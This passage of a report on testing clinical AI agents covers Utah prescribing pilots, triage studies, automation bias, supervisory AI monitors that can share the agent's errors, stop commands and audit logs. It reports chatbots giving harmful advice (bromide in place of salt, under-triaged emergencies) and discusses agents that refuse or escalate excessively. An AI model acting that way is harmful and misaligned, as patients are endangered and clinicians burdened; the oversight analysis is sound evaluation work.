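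The dispute changed the pilot. The board now has a working group that meets regularly with the office, and Doctronic's list no longer includes flecainide, a heart rhythm drug, or butalbital, a barbiturate used for headaches. The office also objected to Doctronic's terms of service, which denied liability for malpractice and capped damages at the greater of $200 or six months of fees. The office now bars companies in the programme from broadly disclaiming liability for medical harm.

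Every prescription still carries a licensed doctor's name, but under the agreement the state won't discipline a doctor solely for being the named prescriber of a renewal that the agent authorised. Patients keep the right to sue. In the later phases, the named doctor will often not have seen the request, so a patient can't assume from the name on the bottle that a doctor has checked the renewal.

### First prescriptions and outside evaluators

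In October 2026 Utah went beyond prescription renewals. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes a pilot by Nolla Health, whose app can prescribe creams and other topical acne treatments to adults who have not had them before. The app examines photographs of the face and structured answers, then picks from a set of approved treatments. It can't prescribe pills or treat severe acne.

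The three pilots follow the same pattern with different numbers:

| | Doctronic | Legion Health | Nolla Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Renew about 190 common drugs | Renew psychiatric drugs | Start and renew topical acne treatments |
| Doctor reviews before issue | 250 patients originally; now 250 prescriptions in each medication group | 250 requests | 100 patients |
| Doctor reviews all cases after issue | Next 1,000 patients | Next 1,000 requests | Next 500 patients, daily |
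| Final stage | 5–10% sample each month | Random sample each month | Sample each week |
| Agreement required | No figure in the signed agreement | Over 98%, then over 99% | Not reported |

Nolla's agent has the hardest task of the three in one respect, since it must diagnose the patient, yet it has the shortest period of advance review. Even with no serious errors in 100 patients, the true rate of serious errors could be as high as 3%. The low stakes partly justify the short review, because the wrong acne cream is much less dangerous than a wrongly renewed blood thinner. Mistaking another condition for acne would be more worrying, and 100 patients may include very few cases where that could happen. Nolla reports that clinicians agreed with over 96% of the agent's recommendations in earlier use, but overall agreement could be that high even if the agent often got such cases wrong.

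Utah approved two other pilots at about the same time. August AI will renew routine prescriptions, and Expect Fitness will design pelvic floor exercise plans for women. Neither pilot had begun by 8 October. The Utah Department of Commerce also announced partnerships with third-party evaluators, who will vet new proposals on clinical and technical grounds. The announcement does not indicate that federal regulators have approved the products, though the Food and Drug Administration has signalled that it does not plan to intervene, according to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

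Doctronic's original 12-month term ended in October 2026. In late November the office's Q&A still covered the pilot but did not mention an extension or a move to phase two for any group of drugs, so it is unclear whether the agent has yet renewed a prescription in Utah without a doctor's prior approval.

### Skin lesions in the NHS

Britain's National Health Service has a longer-running staged release of software called DERM, in which later findings can show whether the software or a dermatologist was right. DERM, made by the London company Skin Analytics, assesses close-up photographs of skin lesions from patients whom family doctors have referred with suspected cancer. It is an image classifier rather than an agent, but it can rule that a patient needs no specialist appointment. In early deployments, a dermatologist reviewed the cases it marked for discharge. Some hospitals later dropped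 this review.

*Real-world post-deployment performance of a novel machine learning-based digital health technology* (Thomas et al., 2023) followed DERM at two hospitals from July 2021 to October 2022. The service handled about 14,500 patient cases, and 8,571 lesions had a confirmed outcome. DERM detected between 96.0% and 97.6% of cancers and classified 15 to 31% of cases as suitable for discharge.

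The confirmed outcomes make these results more informative than Doctronic's agreement rates. If DERM and a dermatologist both call a melanoma harmless, a biopsy can prove both wrong. No comparable test exists for most prescription renewals, because a patient who does badly on an old dose might have done badly on a new one too. However, doctors seldom remove skin lesions that look harmless, so some missed cancers may be among the lesions without a confirmed outcome.

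The hospitals also switched to a newer version during the study. The older version correctly cleared 41 to 49% of benign lesions and the newer one 70 to 73%, with little change in the share of cancers caught. The upgrade could instead have made performance worse, and the hospitals could tell which had happened only because they were still collecting outcomes.

Despite this record, Britain's health technology assessor, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, gave DERM only conditional support in 2025, allowing the NHS to use it for three years while hospitals gathered more evidence, including on how well it works for people with black or brown skin. DERM had by then been used for several years on a single, well-defined task, whereas Doctronic's agent covers about 190 drugs. Under its original agreement, it was to reach the sampling stage after 1,250 patients.

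### The work around the agent

Counts of correct decisions don't measure most of the work of putting an agent into a hospital. *Beyond the Algorithm* (Gallifant et al., 2025) describes this work for an agent at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Boston. The agent reads clinical notes to find and grade side effects of immunotherapy, a cancer treatment that can cause the immune system to attack healthy organs. These side effects are easy to miss in a long record, because a cough in one note and breathlessness in another may be early signs of the same lung inflammation.

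The team interviewed 20 clinicians, engineers and managers who had worked on the project. It estimated that less than 20% of the effort went into the model and its instructions. The rest went into connecting the agent to hospital data, validating it, showing that it was worth its cost, watching for changes in performance, and settling who was responsible for it. The estimate comes from one project, and a simpler agent might need less of this other work, but the rough proportion is plausible. Toronto's kidney model, for example, failed because of an image format.

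Several of these tasks affect safety directly. If a hospital changes its note template, an agent may start to miss side effects it used to find, even if its own software hasn't changed. Someone has to monitor the agent and have the authority to switch it off. A staged release that counts only the agent's decisions could move it to the next stage before anyone has taken on that job.

In Utah, too, Doctronic's agreement gives pharmacists a direct line to its doctors, but a pharmacist who is too busy to use it adds no protection. From phase two onwards, the agreement requires the company to track how often pharmacists escalate renewals. A rate near zero could mean that the renewals are sound or that pharmacists aren't checking them. The office could find out which by planting a few doubtful renewals.

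### What a single incident can show

Once an agent is in use, some of the evidence comes from reports of individual cases. A well-known 2025 report describes a 60-year-old man who wanted to cut chloride out of his diet. After consulting ChatGPT, he replaced table salt with sodium bromide for three months and was hospitalized with hallucinations and paranoia from bromide poisoning. His doctors, who published the case in a journal of the American College of Physicians, never saw his conversation. When they asked an older version of the chatbot a similar question, it also suggested bromide and gave no specific health warning.

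The case shows that this kind of failure can happen, and the doctors' check makes it more believable. Nobody knows how often it happens, because there are no figures for how many people asked similar questions or how many of them came to harm. The same case could have occurred whether the chatbot was dangerous for one user in a thousand or one in ten million.

A single incident can disprove a claim that an error never happens, but it is very weak evidence against a claim that errors are rare. Utah's officials say that hard stops prevent Doctronic's agent from dispensing controlled substances. One confirmed prescription for such a drug would prove that the stops can fail, however many renewals had gone well before.

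The absence of reports is just as hard to interpret. Utah's office had heard of no serious incident after three months, but it would hear of one only if a patient or doctor recognised the harm, connected it to the renewal and reported it. Someone whose kidneys slowly fail on an outdated prescription may never do so. There had also been few renewals, and doctors had approved each one, so the lack of reported incidents is weak evidence of how safely the agent would work alone.

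Incident reports are most useful as a source of new tests. Developers can write a hundred variations of the bromide case and count how many produce dangerous advice, which gives a rate of dangerous advice at least for those questions. A regulator can do the same with a wrongly renewed blood thinner and hold the agent at its current stage until it passes those tests.

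## Testing whether the agent stays under human control

Utah's plan assumes that its renewal agent will keep to the drug list and send doubtful requests to a doctor, and that doctors will notice its mistakes. Any of these assumptions can fail even if the agent is right most of the time. Thongprayoon, Pesce and Cheungpasitporn (2026) argue in *Clinical Artificial Intelligence Agents in Nephrology* that evaluators should therefore judge an agent together with the people and rules around it.

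### Five parts and their measures

Controllability means how reliably people can limit, correct and stop an agent. It has at least five parts, and a study can measure each one separately:

| Part | Main measure | Opposite fault |
|---|---|---|
| Staying within permitted tasks | Share of episodes with an attempted or completed action outside the written scope | Share of permitted requests that the agent refuses |
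| Escalating when it should | Missed escalations, as a share of cases that needed a clinician | Needless escalations, as a share of cases that did not |
| Stopping on command | Share of stop commands obeyed, and the time until the agent's last action | Share of stops that leave a patient's treatment half changed |
| Leaving a record that others can check | Share of actions that an outsider can reconstruct from the log | Time the outsider needs to do so |
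| Having overseers who notice errors | Share of errors that reviewers catch | Share of sound outputs that reviewers make worse |

The right-hand column matters because an agent that refused or escalated everything would do very well on the first two main measures. Suppose 50 of 1,000 renewal requests need a doctor. One agent escalates 49 of the 50 and 475 of the other 950. A less cautious agent escalates 45 of the 50 and 95 of the others. The cautious agent misses four fewer cases, but doctors have to read 524 requests instead of 140. If the longer queue makes them overlook four more patients who need help, the cautious agent no longer has an advantage.

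Ordinary use rarely tests the limits of what an agent is permitted to do, so a study also needs adversarial tests like those outsiders ran on Utah's renewal agent.

### An interviewer that may not advise

Google has tested whether an agent can keep to a narrow task when patients want more from it. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes guardrailed AMIE, a version of Google's agent that interviews patients but must not give them individual advice, including a diagnosis or a recommended treatment, test or referral. After the interview, the agent writes a clinical note and drafts a message with its diagnosis and plan. Nobody watches the chat live, but a physician later reads and edits the note and message, then either sends the message or arranges a follow-up consultation.

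A second program checks every reply for advice before the patient sees it and can rewrite the reply up to three times. The developers added this check because instructions alone might not stop a model tuned to be helpful from giving a diagnosis when a worried patient presses for one.

The study used 60 scenarios with patient actors. Each scenario ran three times, once with AMIE, once with an early-career primary care physician, and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant (clinicians who often work under a doctor's supervision). All had to follow the same rule against giving advice. More experienced physicians then reviewed the notes without knowing who had done the interview, and a separate panel rated the results.

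| | Guardrailed AMIE | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Early-career physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews without individual advice | 90.0% | 91.7% | 71.7% |
| Interviews that definitely contained advice | 0% | 5% | 15% |
| Average share of listed warning signs covered | 64.2% | 51.7% | 40.0% |
| Draft messages the reviewer accepted, with or without edits | 93.3% | 93.3% | 80.0% |

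The rater saw possible advice in six of AMIE's 60 interviews, which is compatible with a true rate of about 4% to 20%. It is also hard to tell what counts as advice. One of AMIE's borderline remarks was that a more detailed log of blood pressure readings would be helpful. Only one person rated each interview, and when three people had labelled an earlier set of AMIE's replies, they agreed on about 80% of them. The early-career physicians did worst, but they were used to giving advice and had not been trained to withhold it, so the study doesn't show that AI is easier to control than doctors in general.

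A strict rule could also cause harm. Taken literally, this one would stop the agent from telling the breathless patient to call an ambulance, so a test of such a guardrail should include emergencies in which staying silent would be wrong.

Reviewing one of AMIE's cases took physicians about 40% less time than a full text consultation had taken in an earlier study. Differences in cases or physicians between the two studies may explain part of that gap. AMIE's notes took slightly longer to review than the clinicians' notes, probably because they were wordier.

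The review itself did not reliably help. The physicians' edits improved AMIE's diagnoses in four of the 60 scenarios and made them worse in 13. The panel thought 26 of the 60 messages lacked appropriate edits. Vedadi and colleagues point out that the reviewers had no training for the task, and that they and the panel may have disagreed about what makes a good note. Reviewers did consistently correct details that AMIE had made up. Still, a physician's approval is weak evidence that a plan is right, and Utah's agreement rates rest on similar approvals.

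### Deciding who needs a doctor now

Guardrailed AMIE passes every case to a physician. A chatbot for the public has to work out which users need one, and how soon.

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, its health service for consumers, on 7 January 2026. Within days, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues began testing how urgently it told people to seek care (*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, 2026). They wrote 30 scenarios, each in two versions, one with only symptoms and history and one that added findings such as laboratory results. They also varied the patient's race and sex, whether family or friends played down the symptoms, and whether obstacles such as insurance made care hard to reach. In each of its 960 responses, ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four options: stay at home, see a doctor within weeks, see one within 24 to 48 hours, or go to the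 emergency department.

In the scenarios with a single right answer, ChatGPT Health advised waiting for an appointment within 24 to 48 hours in 33 of 64 responses to emergencies. In the mildest cases, 83 of 128 responses recommended more care than the patient needed, usually a routine visit. Making it escalate more readily would reduce missed emergencies but increase needless visits.

The 52% rate of missed emergencies comes from tests of only two illnesses, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood). Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 misses. In a supplementary test of stroke, severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a tear in the aorta, ChatGPT Health missed none of 128. The miss rate across both sets is 17%, but six illnesses are too few to estimate the rate for emergencies in general.

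The most worrying result involved the banner that ChatGPT Health can show to link users to a crisis line. For a man who had suicidal thoughts and a method in mind, the banner appeared in all 16 responses when the message contained only his symptoms and history. When the message also included normal blood results, it appeared in none, although those results had no bearing on his risk of suicide. A test that used only one version of the case would have missed this difference.

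Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) questioned the headline figure in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*. The original test required a one-letter answer and did not allow the chatbot to ask questions. The researchers gave six general models the same 60 written cases, without the variations, and changed the format. On the four emergency cases, the models' miss rate was 17% with the original prompt. It rose to 50% when the researchers reworded the cases as a patient might write them and let the models answer freely. It fell to 21% when the models answered the same messages with one letter.

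All the free-text "misses" were scored as 24-to-48-hour advice, but most recommended faster care than that label suggests. A typical answer told the patient to be seen that day, and to go to the emergency department if a blood reading was high. Scorers had to record this conditional advice as a single letter.

This makes the 52% figure a poor estimate of how often such chatbots miss emergencies in ordinary use. It doesn't show that ChatGPT Health is safe, because Fraile Navarro and colleagues could not test it. A conditional plan is also safe only if the patient takes the reading and acts on it, and the volunteers in the Oxford study often failed to use what a model had told them. The researchers propose letting the model ask its questions and scripting the patient's answers in advance, which would come closer to testing an agent.

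Newer models seem to do better, at least on breathing problems. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, ChatGPT-5.5 recommended too little urgency in four of 50 responses to high-risk cases, Gemini 3.5 Flash in eight and Grok 4.1 in 11. *OpenEvidence errs on the safe side in a structured test* (Jia, Omar and colleagues, 2026) examined a tool made for physicians, whose errors leaned towards caution, as the title indicates. Erring towards caution is better for a patient with an emergency, although clinics still have to see the people sent in needlessly.

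### Physicians with wrong advice

If an agent fails to escalate, a reviewing doctor may still catch the error. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of this safeguard, run in Pakistan between June and August 2025. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six invented cases. They could consult suggestions from GPT-4o, and about 70% did. The researchers gave one group error-free suggestions and inserted serious mistakes into the other group's.

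The physicians who received flawed advice scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning. Neither the course nor the freedom to ignore the model fully protected them. But both groups had access to advice, so the gap in scores combines the harm from bad suggestions with any help from good ones. A third group working without AI would have shown whether flawed advice is worse than no advice.

At Penda, by contrast, officers did not fully follow most of the good alerts. A study of human oversight therefore has to count both the bad advice people accept and the good advice they reject.

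Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested a remedy for automation bias in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They gave 72 AI-trained physicians six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors. The control group saw only the recommendations. The other group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a red, amber or green rating based on the average judgement of three models from different families.

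Physicians with the warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher (interval 1.4 to 13.9). If the warnings helped only in the three cases with errors, the average gain in those cases was about 15 points. The result is encouraging, but half of the recommendations were wrong, a much higher share than a doctor would see when supervising a good agent.

### When errors become rare

Suppose an agent errs in 2% of cases and a reviewer catches 70% of the errors. In 1,000 cases there are 20 errors. The reviewer catches 14 of them, and six reach patients. In general:

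errors reaching patients per 1,000 cases = 1,000 × *e* × (1 − *c*)

Here *e* is the agent's error rate and *c* is the share of errors that the reviewer catches. If the agent improves and *c* stays the same, fewer errors reach patients. But someone who has read hundreds of sound cases in a row may start to skim. The falling catch rates in this table are invented to show the effect:

| Agent's error rate | Errors reaching patients if the reviewer always catches 70% | Catch rate if attention falls | Errors reaching patients then |
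|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 6 | 70% | 6 |
| 1% | 3 | 40% | 6 |
| 0.5% | 1.5 | 20% | 4 |

The agent is twice as good in the second row as in the first, yet patients are no safer. Patients are somewhat safer in the third row, but the reviewer reads 1,000 cases to catch one error.

Reviewers can also introduce errors into correct outputs, as some did in the guardrailed AMIE study. If the reviewer wrongly changes 1% of the correct outputs, this adds about ten errors per 1,000 cases. With an agent that errs in 2% of cases, the total is then about 16 errors, fewer than the 20 without review. With the 1% agent and the tired reviewer, the total is also about 16, but that is more than the ten without review. These totals weight all errors equally, so a reviewer who reliably caught the dangerous ones could still be worth keeping.

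A hospital can measure its reviewers' catch rate by planting known errors in the queue and removing any that reviewers miss before they affect care. About 80 planted errors are enough to estimate a 70% catch rate to within ten percentage points. However, frequent planted errors may keep reviewers more alert than they would otherwise be. If a hospital plants an error in only one of every 100 cases, it needs about 8,000 cases to plant 80.

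### A second AI as supervisor

Human review is also slow and expensive, so some developers want another AI system to do most of it. The largest test of this idea is ADVOCATE, a programme of the US government's Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H). ARPA-H asks for two systems in its *Innovative Solutions Opening for Agentic AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Care Transformation (ADVOCATE)* (2026). The first is an agent that looks after people with heart disease at home and can change some of their prescriptions by itself. The second is a supervisory agent that watches the first in real time and decides whether each action can go ahead or needs a clinician. The stated aim is to move past the current practice, in which clinicians approve a model's outputs before anyone acts on them.

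ARPA-H has since chosen three companies to build competing heart agents and Stanford University to build the supervisor. Stanford's design first runs lightweight checks for unusual cases and broken rules, then a more thorough AI audit that includes reasons for each claim. The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory will evaluate the programme independently. Haider Warraich, who manages ADVOCATE, considers the supervisor harder to build than the heart agent, according to Fierce Healthcare's *The Trump administration is creating clinical AI agents*.

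Before the trials in health systems, the heart agent must have a serious error rate below 3%, and the supervisor must score above 95% at judging the agent's accuracy. The solicitation does not define that score. If it means the share of outputs judged correctly, a supervisor that approved everything would pass, because more than 97% of the outputs would contain no serious error. The evaluators need to report separately how many errors the supervisor catches and how many sound outputs it approves.

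A supervisor that caught 95% of serious errors and passed 95% of sound actions would be very useful. Among 1,000 actions with 30 serious errors, it would catch 28 or 29 errors, let one or two reach patients, and wrongly flag about 48 sound actions. Clinicians would review about 77 cases instead of 1,000, and more than one in three would contain a real error, which should help them stay alert.

This calculation assumes that the supervisor catches the agent's errors as reliably as it catches errors in general. If ten of the 30 errors came from faults that the two systems share, the supervisor might miss all ten and one of the others, and eleven errors would reach patients.

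ARPA-H tries to prevent this by requiring the two systems to be developed separately, partly to keep the supervisor from just agreeing with the agent. That should reduce the errors they share through training, though perhaps not by much if both start from similar base models. Even models from different families can make the same mistakes, as the benchmark studies showed. Separate training also can't help when both systems read the same faulty record. If a hospital has stopped the breathless patient's blood thinner but her medication list still includes it, the agent may renew the drug and the supervisor may not flag the error.

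Guardrailed AMIE includes a small supervisor of this kind, a program that checks each reply for advice. It runs on the same base model as the interviewer, Gemini 2.0 Flash, and possible advice still got through in six of 60 interviews. Running the same scenarios without the program would show how much advice it prevented.

Fixed rules are less likely to repeat a model's mistakes. Updoc, one of the three companies building heart agents, allows an action only if it passes a set of rules written by clinicians and kept separate from the model that talks to the patient. Such rules can block a forbidden drug however persuasive the model's reasons are, but they cover only the dangers the clinicians thought to include, and they depend on the same medication list as the model.

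To measure shared errors, evaluators should collect mistakes the agent actually made, since invented ones may be easier to spot, and count how many the supervisor missed. They should then give the same mistakes to human reviewers, because a clinician who reads the same incomplete record may miss them too.

### Stop commands and logs

Stopping and record-keeping seem to have had less testing than escalation. In the Boston study of AMIE, no chat met the criteria for a safety stop, so the study doesn't show how the system behaves when someone stops it. If the heart agent's reasoning gets worse, ADVOCATE requires the supervisor to trigger a hard stop and switch the agent to a safe mode. ADVOCATE's numerical targets cover matters such as accuracy, uncertainty and response time, but none measures whether the stop works.

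A direct test would issue stop commands at random moments in a sandbox, including between two linked actions. For example, an agent replacing one blood thinner with another might receive the command after cancelling the old drug but before ordering the new one. If it halts at once, it obeys the command but leaves the patient unprotected against clots. The safe mode therefore has to alert a named clinician who can finish or reverse the change, and the test should measure how long that takes.

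ADVOCATE also requires the supervisor to keep a full log of the agent's activities. Evaluators can check the log by giving a sample to someone outside the project, who tries to reconstruct what the agent saw, what it did and which version of the software was running. The evaluators should then compare this reconstruction with the hospital's own list of orders and messages. The log should come from the software that carries out the agent's actions, because the agent's own account of them may be incomplete or wrong.

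## Designing a prospective study: endpoints, numbers of patients and model changes

Even if people can reliably limit and stop an agent, a prospective study with a comparison group is needed to show that it helps patients at an acceptable risk. Suppose a developer has built an agent that adjusts blood-pressure drugs for people at home. It reads measurements from an arm cuff, asks about side effects, orders blood tests and changes doses. It has already gone through case replay, silent running and a small supervised study. The developer now wants to know whether it can work without a doctor approving each change.

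### A protocol for a blood-pressure agent

Fixing the protocol in advance keeps researchers from later picking whichever outcome looks best. Cruz Rivera, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Guidelines for clinical trial protocols for interventions involving artificial intelligence*, set out what such a document should cover. Their checklist, SPIRIT-AI, adds 15 items to SPIRIT, the general standard for trial protocols. For the blood-pressure agent, the main entries might look like this:

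| Part of the protocol | Choice for the imagined trial |
|---|---|
| Intended use | Adults on at least one blood-pressure drug whose home readings remain too high; no pregnancy or advanced kidney disease |
| Permitted actions | Change a dose or add a drug from a list of ten, and order kidney and potassium tests; everything else goes to the patient's clinician |
| Comparison | Usual care, with the same home cuff |
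| Primary outcome | Treatment failure within six months, meaning death, or an emergency visit or hospital admission due to blood pressure or its treatment |
| Main measure of benefit | Average blood pressure over 24 hours |
| Harm outcomes | Fainting, injuries from falls, kidney damage, dangerous potassium levels |
| Measures of control | The five from the previous section, from staying within permitted tasks to reviewers' catch rate |
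| Subgroups | People over 75, people with kidney disease, people who need an interpreter |
| Oversight | An independent safety board that can stop the trial |

Both groups get a cuff because measuring at home may itself improve treatment. The agent's patients will still have their doses changed far more often than those in the other group, and in the Stanford insulin trial frequent adjustment probably explained most of the benefit. A third group, in which nurses adjust doses on the agent's schedule, would show whether the agent does better than nurses who adjust doses as often, but it would make the trial 50% larger.

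Like the Kenyan trial, this one assigns each clinician and all their patients to the same group. It randomizes clinicians separately within each clinic, which keeps the two groups evenly spread across clinics.

Blood pressure is a surrogate outcome, a measurement that stands in for what patients care about, in this case strokes, heart attacks and death. It is one of the better surrogates because many large trials have found that drugs that lower it also prevent strokes. But a treatment can improve a surrogate and still harm patients. In the 1980s doctors gave flecainide and similar drugs to heart attack survivors because the drugs suppressed irregular heartbeats, until a placebo-controlled trial found that patients who took them died more often.

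An agent adds another problem because it bases its decisions on the same readings that researchers might use to evaluate it. If it asks for a second measurement whenever the first is high, the recorded blood pressure falls while the patient's actual blood pressure does not change. The trial therefore measures benefit with a separate 24-hour monitor whose readings the agent never receives.

The primary outcome is treatment failure rather than average blood pressure, because an agent could reach an excellent average by overtreating people. A single count of failures keeps the trial to a feasible size, but it can hide a trade between harms, since twenty fewer strokes and twenty more broken hips would look like no change. Scridon, Halațiu and Cozac (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation*, argue that researchers should assess benefit,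 side effects, adherence and safety jointly instead of combining them in one measure. They write about heart-rhythm drugs, but their argument also applies to blood-pressure treatment. The blood-pressure trial can use the combined count to set its size and also report each component.

They would also treat death and stopping the drug as competing events, meaning events that prevent the outcome of interest. Suppose the agent makes some patients so dizzy that they stop treatment. If the analysis drops them as missing data, the remaining patients look well treated.

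The trial should check for harm equally thoroughly in both groups. The agent asks about dizziness every week, while a busy clinic may not ask for months, so the agent's patients would report more dizziness even if they had no more of it. Callers who don't know which group a patient is in should ask everyone the same questions on the same dates. SPIRIT-AI also requires a plan for finding and analysing the system's errors, or a reason for not having one. In this trial, physicians would review every case that ended in harm, and also a random sample of dose decisions, because most wrong doses won't hurt anyone within six months.

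Stopping rules work at three levels. For one patient, a systolic pressure below 100 or a fainting episode suspends further dose increases and alerts the clinician. For the agent, a single completed action outside the drug list switches it off for everybody, since all patients are on the same software and a fault could affect them all that day. For the trial, the safety board decides whether to continue. Its members work for neither the developer nor the hospitals, they alone see the results by group while the trial runs, and at least one should be able to read the agent's logs.

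If the board runs the usual statistical test at the 5% level at each of five meetings, it has about a 14% chance of finding a difference where none exists. The protocol therefore fixes the dates of the tests and requires stronger evidence at the early ones. It might let the board stop the study early for harm but not for good blood-pressure results, because stopping then would leave the data on harm incomplete.

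### How many patients

By the rule of three, a study needs about 30,000 cases without serious harm to bound the rate of serious harm below 1 in 10,000, far more than the 250 per drug group in Utah's first phase. If one case causes serious harm, the study needs about 47,000 cases.

Counting dose changes instead of patients doesn't solve the problem. If 7,800 patients had four dose changes each, the study would include 31,200 changes, but changes in the same patient are not independent. Even if they were, a risk of 1 in 10,000 per change would be a risk of 4 in 10,000 per patient.

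People on blood-pressure drugs have strokes and falls no matter who chooses the dose, so reviewers would have to judge what caused each event, as they did in Kenya. Comparing event rates between the groups is impractical for harms this rare. If 10 in 10,000 patients have a serious event under usual care, a trial would need about 2.2 million patients per group for a 90% chance of detecting a rise to 11 in 10,000.

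A trial of the more common treatment failures is feasible. It would test for non-inferiority, which requires four choices. The first is the expected failure rate, here 2% in both groups, roughly what the Kenyan trial found. The margin, δ, is the largest increase that the researchers would accept, here one percentage point. Alpha is the chance of passing an agent that is worse by exactly the margin. It is 0.025 and one-sided, because the trial only needs to rule out that the agent is too much worse. Power is the chance of passing an agent that is truly as good as usual care, here 90%. The number of patients per group is then:

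*n* = (*z*₁ + *z*₂)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / δ²

The two *z* values are distances on the normal curve, 1.96 for alpha and 1.28 for power, and *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the failure rates. The formula gives 10.5 × 0.0392 / 0.0001, or about 4,120 patients per group.

The formula assumes that patients' outcomes are independent, but a clinician's habits can affect the outcomes of all their patients. The intraclass correlation, ρ, is the share of the variation in outcomes that comes from differences between clinicians. With *m* patients per clinician, the required number of patients is multiplied by the design effect, 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ. For 90 patients per clinician and a correlation of 0.01, the design effect is 1.89, so the trial needs about 7,800 patients per group, or 15,600 patients and 174 clinicians in all.

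These figures are sensitive to the assumptions, some of which are little more than guesses before the trial starts:

| Change to the plan | Patients per group |
|---|---|
| None | 7,800 |
| 30 patients per clinician instead of 90 | 5,300 |
| Agent's true failure rate is 2.3%, not 2% | 17,100 |
| Intraclass correlation of 0.05 | 22,400 |
| Margin of half a percentage point | 31,100 |

The easiest way to improve the design is to recruit more clinicians with fewer patients each, though every clinician needs training and a working connection to the agent. The correlation between patients of the same clinician is worth estimating in a pilot study, because a wrong guess could leave the trial with a third of the patients it needs.

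The choice of margin is a value judgement. A margin of one percentage point means accepting up to ten extra failures per 1,000 patients, a 50% increase over usual care. If the failure rate under usual care turns out to be only 1%, lower than expected, the same margin would allow twice as many failures with the agent. The protocol should therefore also limit the relative increase.

Sloppy conduct also makes it easier for an agent to pass a non-inferiority trial. If clinicians override the agent or patients ignore it, the two groups receive much the same care and the agent passes. Researchers therefore need to analyze all patients in the groups they were assigned to, and run a second analysis limited to patients whose doses the agent actually managed.

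Trials with a surrogate outcome need far fewer patients, which explains much of their appeal. If blood pressure varies between patients with a standard deviation of 15 points, about 1,000 patients per group would be enough to detect an average difference of three points, after allowing for clustering. But such a trial could leave the difference in failure rates uncertain by about 1.7 percentage points either way, so a developer could truthfully report better blood pressure while knowing very little about harm.

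The same difficulty arises for subgroups within the large trial. If a tenth of the patients have kidney disease, each group includes 780 of them, and the difference in their failure rates is uncertain by about 1.4 percentage points either way. That is wider than the margin for the whole trial, so the trial could not show that the agent is safe for these patients, who are the most likely to be hurt by a wrong dose.

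Few trials so far have come close to these numbers. In *Reporting Gaps and Challenges in Randomized Trials of Generative AI*, Ko, Hwang and colleagues (2026) reviewed 73 randomised trials of generative AI for medical purposes published up to early April 2026. The median trial had 100 participants, and all 73 together had 24,150, about one and a half times as many as the imagined trial. Regulators have not settled on a number. Lenz (2026) reports in *Regulating a Moving Target* that the US Food and Drug Administration published a discussion paper in August to ask the public for advice on outcomes and sample sizes.

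### Learning from fewer patients

Several designs get more information out of each patient, and each of them adds an assumption that could be wrong.

Near-misses are errors that a check caught or that happened to cause no injury. For example, the agent might raise the dose of a drug that increases potassium in a patient whose potassium is already high, and a pharmacist might block the order. Physicians who don't know who chose the dose can grade such errors by how much harm they could have done. 300 cases without a near-miss are enough to show that the near-miss rate is below 1 in 100. If one near-miss in 100 would have led to serious harm, this implies a serious harm rate below 1 in 10,000. However, that ratio may be wrong, because an agent might make very few small errors and an occasional terrible one. Nobody can check the ratio without observing some of the serious harm that the trial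 is trying to avoid.

Enrichment means recruiting more of the patients who are most likely to come to harm. Suppose the riskiest tenth of patients account for half of all serious harm. An overall rate of 1 in 10,000 then corresponds to 1 in 2,000 in this tenth, and ruling out a higher rate takes 6,000 cases without serious harm instead of 30,000. The calculation works only if doctors know which patients are at risk. An enriched trial would be no better than an ordinary one at finding failures unrelated to age or kidney function, such as the agent misreading a blood pressure typed in the wrong order.

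In a sequential design, researchers analyse results as they accumulate and stop the study once the results cross a boundary fixed beforehand. This design needs fewer patients on average when the agent is clearly dangerous or clearly fine. It assumes that early patients resemble later ones, which may not hold if clinics start with their easiest cases. It also does little to reduce the number of patients needed if recruitment finishes before the six-month outcomes arrive.

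In a stepped-wedge trial, every clinic starts with usual care and then switches to the agent, in random order, until all of them use it. Each clinic serves partly as its own comparison, so lasting differences between clinics matter less. The design suits a health system that has already decided to introduce the agent everywhere. However, agent care always comes after usual care in each clinic, so the analysis has to separate the agent's effect from other changes over the same period. For example, blood pressure tends to fall in warm weather, so a rollout from January to July would make the agent look more effective than it is unless the analysis removed the seasonal trend. The effect of a software update halfway through the trial would be harder to remove.

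Bayesian methods combine new results with earlier evidence, which is expressed as a probability distribution called a prior. Suppose researchers want to show that a harm occurs in at most 1 in 1,000 cases. This normally takes 3,000 cases without the harm, and an earlier study of the agent had 2,000. If they judge that each earlier case is worth half a new one, they need about 2,000 more. Because this weight determines how many new cases they need, they should set it before seeing new data, with input from someone other than the developer. An earlier study with closer supervision, healthier patients or a different base model may deserve almost no weight.

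Grading near-misses seems the most useful of these methods for studying an agent, because the agent's logs record every decision, including those that harmed nobody. The graded near-misses would support the main comparison of treatment failures but couldn't replace it.

### When the model changes

The Kenyan trial, which used GPT-4o, enrolled its patients in the spring of 2025, and newer models had surpassed GPT-4o before the results appeared. The blood-pressure trial might need a year for recruitment, six months for follow-up and several more months for analysis. By then the supplier will probably have replaced the base model more than once.

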